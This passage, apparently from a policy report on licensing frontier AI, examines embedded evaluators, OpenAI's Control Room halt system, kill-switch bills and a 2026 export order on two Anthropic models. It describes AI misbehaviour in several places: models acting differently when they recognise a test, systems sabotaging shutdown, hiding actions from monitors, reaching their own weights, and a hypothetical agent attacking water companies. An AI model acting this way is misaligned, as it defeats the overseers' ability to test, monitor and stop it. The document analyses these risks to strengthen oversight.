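| Who chooses the examiner | NRC | OCC | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Right of access | Immediate, like a plant employee's | All the bank's affairs | Timely, on request |
| Source of money | Mostly fees that the NRC charges operators | Fees that the OCC charges banks | The developer that hires the verifier |
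| Usual limit on a posting | Seven years | Five years for the examiner in charge | None in the bill |

A nuclear plant must give its inspectors free office space, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Bank examiners can question a bank's officers under oath. The right of access comes with the plant's licence or the bank's charter, so inspectors and examiners don't have to negotiate each visit. However, the Fourth Amendment's rules on warrants affect how far such a right can extend to other industries.

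Rotation matters because an inspector who works alongside a plant's managers for ten years may come to see its risks as they do, or start hoping for a job there. Under banking law, a senior examiner must also generally wait a year before working for a bank they examined, and it is a crime for a bank to make most kinds of loan to its own examiner. The FRONTIER Act leaves conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to later regulations, which should include limits on the length of postings and a waiting period.

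Resident inspectors don't run the plant, but they also report to an agency that can order it to shut down. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral would give a verifier some of this backing. Under S. 5061, the NSA would have to rely on another part of government to act in time.

The nuclear model's staffing would be harder to copy. A reactor changes little from year to year, so the NRC can train people to inspect it. Frontier models change every few months, and the people who understand them best can earn far more at the companies than in government. Private verifiers could pay more than government, but the bill lets each developer choose its own verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to please developers. A regulator could remove much of this incentive, while keeping the higher pay, by assigning verifiers itself.

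### What Anthropic has agreed with METR

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervision as a precedent when the company committed to embedded evaluators in September. The following month the company gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

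METR's first big assessment from inside Anthropic gave the company more control. The work began in August, before the October announcement, and METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

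A House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing information or the unredacted report. White wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping such information from competitors, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a regulator bound by confidentiality. Under the FRONTIER Act, American officials could read a verifier's full report on request. A British committee would still need Anthropic's consent to see it, unless Parliament passed a similar law or compelled the company to hand it over.

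### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's agreements, announced in November, are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors, and sets out procedures for redactions, disclosure periods and disputes. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September.

Apollo has the largest published role. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what employees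 tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire will study models' internals mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

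Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

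OpenAI has no general veto over Transluce's report, but the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before a report appears. A delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. A licence condition should set a maximum delay and let the examiner tell the regulator immediately.

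Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would discourage an employee who wanted to report something quietly. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

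### Too few examiners, and who pays them

METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people a little over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly six months of one person's work on a single question. In 2012 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase alone, and traders in the bank's London office still lost more than $6 billion that year.

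The shortage of evaluators affects legal duties as well as the quality of the work. The Code of Practice excuses developers that can't find an evaluator. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers wouldn't have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one able to take on a client. If few organisations applied for licences, the duty could take a long time to come into force. The bill does at least require an annual report to Congress on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are.

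More money is going into evaluation, though much of it comes from the industry. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture, which will also evaluate Anthropic's models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A partnership of that size is in tension with Anthropic's own view that evaluators shouldn't depend on the companies they assess.

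METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment for its assessment, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. But refusing fees doesn't remove every tie. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

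A licence could give examiners authority, because a company that expelled its examiner would lose the right to deploy. It would do less about social ties between examiners and company staff in a field this small. To keep examiners from depending on the companies for money, the best approach is to charge every licence holder a fee and have the regulator pay the examiners. In a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, auditors reported factories' pollution more accurately under a package of reforms that included assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool. The FRONTIER Act has weaker safeguards on pay. It forbids payment that depends on the result of its yearly audits, but it doesn't expressly apply that rule to verifiers.

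### Keeping the weights safe

Each additional person with access to a model's weights gives thieves another way to steal them. Evaluators are small organisations, and attackers have already targeted one. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

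The safest arrangement is for examiners to work on the developer's machines, where they can run tests and measure a model's internals without taking away a copy of the weights. The FRONTIER Act allows developers to require on-site review and restrict copying during the yearly audits. However, the developer controls the equipment during on-site work and could watch what the examiner looks at. A resident examiner should therefore have a separate workspace and a way to send findings to the regulator without the company reading them.

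### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a model might follow the rules throughout an examination and break them in ordinary work. This is one reason Apollo thinks tests just before release are insufficient. More realistic tests help, but an examiner can't be sure that a model hasn't recognised them.

Higher levels of access are more valuable because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An examiner with the developer's logs can compare the model's conduct in tests with its conduct in real use. An examiner with access to the chain of thought and the internals can look for signs that the model recognised the test, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached an answer. A regulator should give more weight to a clean record in real use than to a clean test result, and should make the licence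 conditional on continued access rather than a single pass before release.

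## Shutdown capability and emergency orders

An examiner's warning is of little use unless somebody can stop the model. The term "kill switch" covers two separate arrangements. The first is a duty on the company to maintain the technical means to stop its own system, much as a factory must fit emergency stops to its machines. The second is a government power to order a stop in an emergency, before a full hearing. Neither is enough alone, because the company cannot carry out an order without the technical means, and it may have strong commercial reasons not to stop the system voluntarily.

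### What a switch can stop

A developer that hosts its own model can halt a training run, usually losing only the work done since the last checkpoint. It can also stop inference (the computing that produces the model's output) for everyone at once, slow the model down, close one customer's account, or move customers to an older version. Once inference stops, an agent that relies on the developer's servers gets no further output from the model, wherever the rest of its software runs.

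An agent operator can be more selective about what it shuts down. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). It blocks the credentials the agent needs to reach other software. A hospital could use such a switch to cut off a faulty scheduling agent while its other agents kept running.

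Stopping a model doesn't stop everything it has started. If an agent has launched a program that deletes files overnight, the program will keep deleting them after the model stops, and the operator must find it and stop it separately. A sudden halt can also cause damage, for example by leaving a payroll half paid. Operators therefore need a fallback, such as an older model or staff who can take over.

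A developer's shutdown switch cannot stop copies of a model run from weights that people have already downloaded or stolen. For downloaded models, the shutdown condition would have to apply to the business running the copy, as with logging.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system for halting models on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system tracks every research job that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

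凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI can halt a training job. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the inference software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. A cache, which temporarily stores recent permissions, delays the halt. OpenAI wants to shorten this delay until the halt is immediate.

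If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the inference software rejects all requests that depend on it until the service returns, which engineers call failing closed. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore cut off the model it runs on.

The 35 seconds start when a person or program decides to stop the job. Under a rule OpenAI adopted in August, a flagged process halts if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. An agent that takes a step every five seconds would complete 360 steps in those 30 minutes and only seven more during the halt. A licence condition should therefore limit the whole period from alert to halt. That limit still wouldn't cover the longest delay in the Hugging Face case, when OpenAI took about two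 months to understand what its engineers had noticed.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to others. Its public products have separate takedown procedures. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has got online, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. All of this is voluntary, so OpenAI could abandon it. Under a licence, a regulator could require a live demonstration and further ones without warning.

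### Chips that need a renewed licence

Control Room depends on the company that runs the computers, whereas a hardware licence would build the control into the chip. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an AI chip that would work only with valid authorisation. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes another proposal, which would add a small processor holding a digital certificate that a regulator might have to renew periodically.

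The regulator would sign a certificate allowing a chip to run until a certain date. The chip would check the signature and stop, or refuse large jobs, once the date had passed. The regulator could shut the chip down by withholding the next certificate, without having to find or contact it, so the method could work on an operator's own machines and the downloaded models on them.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out. The second processor could require an unexpired licence only for computations above a certain size. It could also block the chip if the owner failed to install a firmware update, which might be due every three months. Opening the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys, and could also blow microscopic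 fuses that permanently disable the chip. The chip's owner could control the rules, or a group of states could control them by mutual agreement.

The authors are confident that some version of hardware licensing is feasible, but they say several technical problems remain and early versions may be less secure. Setting the length of the licence also involves a trade-off. A chip with a three-month licence could keep running for weeks after the regulator decided to stop it. A one-hour licence would stop it much sooner, but a fault in the renewal service could then halt every hospital and bank that used the chips. Hardware licences therefore look better suited to enforcing a revocation than to stopping an emergency, and they would not affect chips already in data centres.

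### Stop duties in California and the EU

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. SB 1047, a bill from State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have needed to be able to shut down the training run, the model, and any modified versions under its control. The words "under its control" mattered to open-source developers, who had feared that an earlier draft made them responsible for other people's copies. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

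Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, the frontier safety law he signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A business must suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Like the logging rules, these duties don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest.

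For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. This process suits a dispute over inadequate safeguards but would be slow against an agent that was attacking a power company.

### Who may order a shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would impose a duty on companies and give the government a power. It covers businesses that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. The Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency would write the detailed rules and could change who is covered.

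The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The agency would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as throttling a system, disabling one capability or moving operations to a backup. The bill doesn't require companies to test any of these measures. A technical defect is not a violation if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose kill switch failed in an emergency might owe no penalty.

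The Homeland Security Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, such as a system getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

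Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The section does not require a shutdown switch.

In October, Politico published a third design, a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

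| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and intelligence chiefs | Commerce Secretary | A court, at the government's request |
| Finding | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Duration | No expiry date | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | As the court orders |
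| Review | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then an appeals court | Hearing in the department, then a court once the order is final | A judge decides first |
| Models used only in-house | Not covered | Covered | |

The worst fault in the AI Kill Switch Act is that its emergency orders have no expiry date. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the government would never have to show that the danger still existed.

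In June, Anthropic asked Congress to give the government authority to block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). A government order then suspended two of its models for 18 days. Anthropic later objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power in the Senate draft, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relays a report by Punchbowl. The suspension makes it understandable that Anthropic wants a judge involved.

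Going to court first need not be slow, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the harm can't wait. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it by up to another 14. It would be harder for officials to produce good evidence within hours of learning about the danger. They would probably have it only if it came from an examiner or logs, so the other two licence conditions are more important under Anthropic's design than under the alternatives.

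Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress convened, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats have since elected him to their fourth-highest post, and they will control the House from January. That improves the bill's prospects if he has to reintroduce it.

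### One incident under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose a developer uses a new model in-house for security work, and the model's agents break into the control systems of several water companies. The developer's verifier concludes on 1 March that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary thinks the danger is too urgent to give the developer notice, and serves a provisional order as soon as the referral arrives. Under the deadlines in the bill text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, events could run as follows.

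| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 March | The 72-hour limit for the verifier's referral expires. The Secretary receives the referral and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 7 March | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 14 March | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing, which it does |
| 13 April | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
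| 17 April | The Secretary issues a final order, one day before the provisional order would lapse, and the developer sues |
| 27 April | Deadline for the court to set a timetable |
| 16 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it |

The model could be out of use for 134 days before the government had to justify a renewal. During the first 44 days, no court could examine the evidence, although the developer could still bring a constitutional claim. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it, but the Secretary would also decide the outcome. A court could later overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

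If the Secretary hadn't decided by 18 April, the provisional order would lapse, and the department couldn't issue another on the same facts. The developer could also get the order lifted sooner by fixing the problem. If it changed the model and applied for release on 20 March, the Secretary would have to answer by 3 April and lift the order if the imminent risk had gone.

The order could be narrow, for example denying the model access to security tools while allowing other work. By default, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by making a small change and releasing the model under a new name. Breaking the order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

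Agent operators would get less protection. The department must publish final orders but need not publish provisional ones, so a hospital might not learn of a provisional order until its agents stopped working. The AI Kill Switch Act is better on this point because it requires the company to notify operators and users where practicable.

These two bills would work better combined. A licence could combine the AI Kill Switch Act's duty to build a switch with section 8's time limits and requirement for fresh findings. It should also let a judge review a provisional order within about two weeks, since restraining orders already work on that timescale.

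### Kill switches in financial markets

Stock markets have comparable rules because a faulty trading program can lose money faster than people can work out what is wrong. In the US, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers that send orders directly to an exchange to have automatic controls. These must block orders that exceed a set financial limit or look like mistakes before they reach the market. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

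The EU's rule is closer to a kill switch. Since 2018, Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at every exchange they use. They must know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to reach somebody who does. The function can't reverse completed trades, just as a halt on an AI agent can't undo what the agent has already done.

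The failure of Knight Capital, a large American broker, shows that a rule can achieve little by itself. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, customers' orders set off an old program on the eighth server. The check that should have stopped the program once it had bought or sold enough no longer worked, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

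Rule 15c3-5 was already in force. Knight's controls didn't stop the orders, and the firm had no written procedure for responding. In one attempt to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program on those servers too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule, and a rival took over the firm in 2013.

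Controls worked better at Citigroup in London in May 2022. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it, and the trader cancelled the rest after $1.4 billion had been sold, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the bank in 2024.

The trading cases are a strong argument for shutdown drills at AI companies. A regulator could pick an agent at random and time how long the company takes to stop it and any programs it has started. The licence should also require a named person on duty at all hours who can order a halt without the sales department's approval. Both measures would have helped Knight, and neither needs new technology.

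### Objections to the bills

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it is "dangerously unclear" who would use the shutdown switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified.

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act conflict over who could order restrictions on a model in an emergency. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through that section, unless another law expressly referred to it. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a company facing a Homeland Security order under the AI Kill Switch Act could argue that only Commerce had the power to issue it.

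It is also unclear when the AI Kill Switch Act would apply. Hiding a single harmless action from a monitor would count as a covered incident, and the main protection against overreaction is the requirement that an order be "proportionate". Yet the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, might not qualify. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the break-in began in a test and used an unreleased model. Homeland Security could argue that attacking another company's real systems was no longer part of the test, but a clearer definition would be better.

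The sponsors made their case in July, three months before Klaassen and Frazier wrote, in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. They said that no rule required developers to keep a working means of intervention, and that graduated steps would match the response to the severity of the incident. They also noted that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down Anthropic's models. This last point is their best answer, because officials who lack a shutdown statute will use whatever other power they have, with fewer limits. That is a reason to have a statute, but it doesn't justify leaving out an expiry date.

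Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supported the bill, argued that developers able to shut down their agents would release products faster and win customers. If so, many companies will build shutdown switches without a law, as OpenAI and MuleSoft have. The stronger reason for a legal duty is that a company may hesitate to use its switch when stopping its agents would lose it customers.

An opinion article in CyberScoop warns that mandatory controls could create weaknesses for attackers to exploit. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption chips whose spare keys officials would hold, and argues for compulsory security testing and clear liability instead. The comparison doesn't fit either bill well, because both leave the shutdown switch with the company, which can already close accounts and turn off servers, rather than giving the government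 its own. The warning applies much more to hardware licences, because someone who stole the regulator's signing key could keep banned chips running, and an attacker who disabled the renewal service could stop lawful ones.

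## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

Six weeks before the two House shutdown bills appeared, the US government forced two frontier models offline, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It used export law, which let the Commerce Department demand a licence for them even though no statute requires one for AI models.

### A voluntary scheme and its disclaimer

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after an earlier Mythos model's hacking ability had alarmed officials. The order directed agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and directed the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

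Section 3(c) of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause doesn't forbid officials to use powers they already have under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. Section 5 also says that the order creates no right enforceable in court. Commerce acted under another law ten days after the order.

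### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It could not reliably check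 users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Agent operators lost access without warning. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, cautioned that the restriction could apply to autonomous agents and internal tools that send requests to the models. A hospital whose scheduling agent ran on Fable 5 would have had to move it to another model. To use Fable 5 again while the restriction lasted, the hospital might have needed to check the nationality of every employee whose requests reached the model. Those checks would not have shown whether the agent was behaving safely.

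### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, can impose this requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

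Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export regulation also lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Yet the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality, including a Canadian engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa.

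It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

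Commerce's best reply may be that access could leak the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unpersuasive because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

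Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another theory: a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use, say, a cyberweapon. This is a more natural reading of the rules. It supports blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers.

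### How far courts can review the order

A company can normally ask a federal court to strike down an agency decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence. The Export Control Reform Act removes that route for most decisions made under it. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, or argue that the department went beyond its powers, but the second argument rarely succeeds.

FedEx brought such a challenge in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), objecting that Commerce held carriers liable for illegal exports they didn't know they were carrying. A federal district court in Washington dismissed the case. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022, saying it would intervene only for a clear and extreme departure from the statute. A court applying that test to the Anthropic letter could find Commerce's reading of "export" weak and still let it stand.

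One customer, a legal software company called Legion LegalTech with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the suit once the government lifted the restrictions. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the department had acted lawfully.

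### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a jailbreak (a way around Fable 5's safeguards). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that it had refused. Rozenshtein recounts that Sacks thought the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable. Kessler told the House committee that the government based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports a separate worry about Mythos, which officials thought Anthropic had released to partners too closely linked to China.

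In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws. The company argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

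Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 while leaving the others on sale did little to improve security. The difference in treatment also added to suspicions of retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

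But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government published no evaluation to compare with the results. An independent examiner with access to the model would have been most useful here, because both sides could have argued from the same tests and Lutnick would have had evidence to cite in his letter.

### The clearances of 26 and 30 June

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on an approved list. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Licence conditions usually govern how the holder behaves, but here a cabinet secretary decided which customers the company could supply.

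Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had reported. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. His letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic, listed in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

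| Commitment | Nearest monitoring condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proactively detect and address security risks | Logging, since a developer needs records to detect misuse | Which records to keep, and for how long |
| Cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Evaluator access | Who may test a model, and what else they may see |
| Report malicious activity to the government | Incident reporting | What counts as malicious, and how soon to report it |

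According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic also agreed to report the security risks it found. The company had already begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. On the day of the letter, it separately offered government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help.

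Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. The first ground is much like revoking a licence for breach of a condition. The second is broader, because Anthropic could keep every commitment and still lose the right to offer its models to foreigners. Lutnick did not need to require a kill switch in the letter, because Anthropic had just taken both models offline within hours.

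### What a real licence would have added

Four House members, two from each party, identified the gaps on 18 June. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the requirement, who would decide and how long it would take. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and whether the department had judged other models by the same standard. Two of them, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, later sponsored the shutdown bills.

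With published criteria, Anthropic would have known before the launch how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model. At a hearing, the company could have put its comparison with other models to a neutral decision-maker. Instead, it had to comply first and then negotiate with the department that had issued the order. The requirement also had no expiry date, unlike a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. Even with these safeguards, Lutnick could have acted just as quickly on 12 June and given his reasons in writing the following week.

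### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

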